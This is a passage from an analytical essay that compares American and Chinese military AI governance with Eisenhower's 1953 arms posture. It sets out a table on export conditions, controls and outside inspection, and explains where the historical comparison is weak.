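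| Do conditions bind the giver? | Mostly not. Buyers must meet American security standards, while the Pentagon wants models for "any lawful use". The Shenzhen agreement would bind it. | Xinhua reports aims for WAICO but no limits on members. Rules for the Chinese military are unknown. The Shenzhen agreement would bind it. |
| Do controls come before exports? | Partly. Chip controls came before the export packages, but the rule on rented chips came after the renting had started. | Unknown. |
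| Who outside the government checks? | Nobody with a formal right to inspect the seven Pentagon projects, as far as the strategy shows. Journalists and researchers can read the strategy but not its annex. | Unknown. Xinhua names no outside inspector for WAICO or for military AI. |

The table contains more criticism of the United States and more unknowns for China, but this does not mean that China is behaving better. The Pentagon published a strategy that its critics can quote, while China has published less for critics to assess.

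### Where the comparison with 1953 is weak

Neither country matches the 1953 case very well. Eisenhower's government built up its arms while trying to look restrained, and historians now have the records to prove it. The United States today has a visible military buildup but makes little effort to look restrained. China does make that effort, but its military programme is too secret to compare with its public statements.

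The most important of those records was a count of warheads, and no such count exists for AI weapons. Civilian and military work often share the same models, so it is unclear what to count. According to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, a Pentagon AI platform had attracted more than 800,000 users since its launch in December, but they may use it mostly for office work. The number of chips the military controls would be a better measure, though still a poor guide to what the systems can do.

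Historians can argue about Eisenhower's motives because they have his diary, the minutes of his meetings and Jackson's memo about the arms buildup. Nobody outside the two governments has the equivalent papers for WAICO, the American export programme or the Shenzhen agreement. An official in Washington or Beijing may have written a memo much like Jackson's, or argued seriously for restraint.

An observer in December 1954 would have faced the same difficulty, and would have had to write "unknown" beside several of the five questions.
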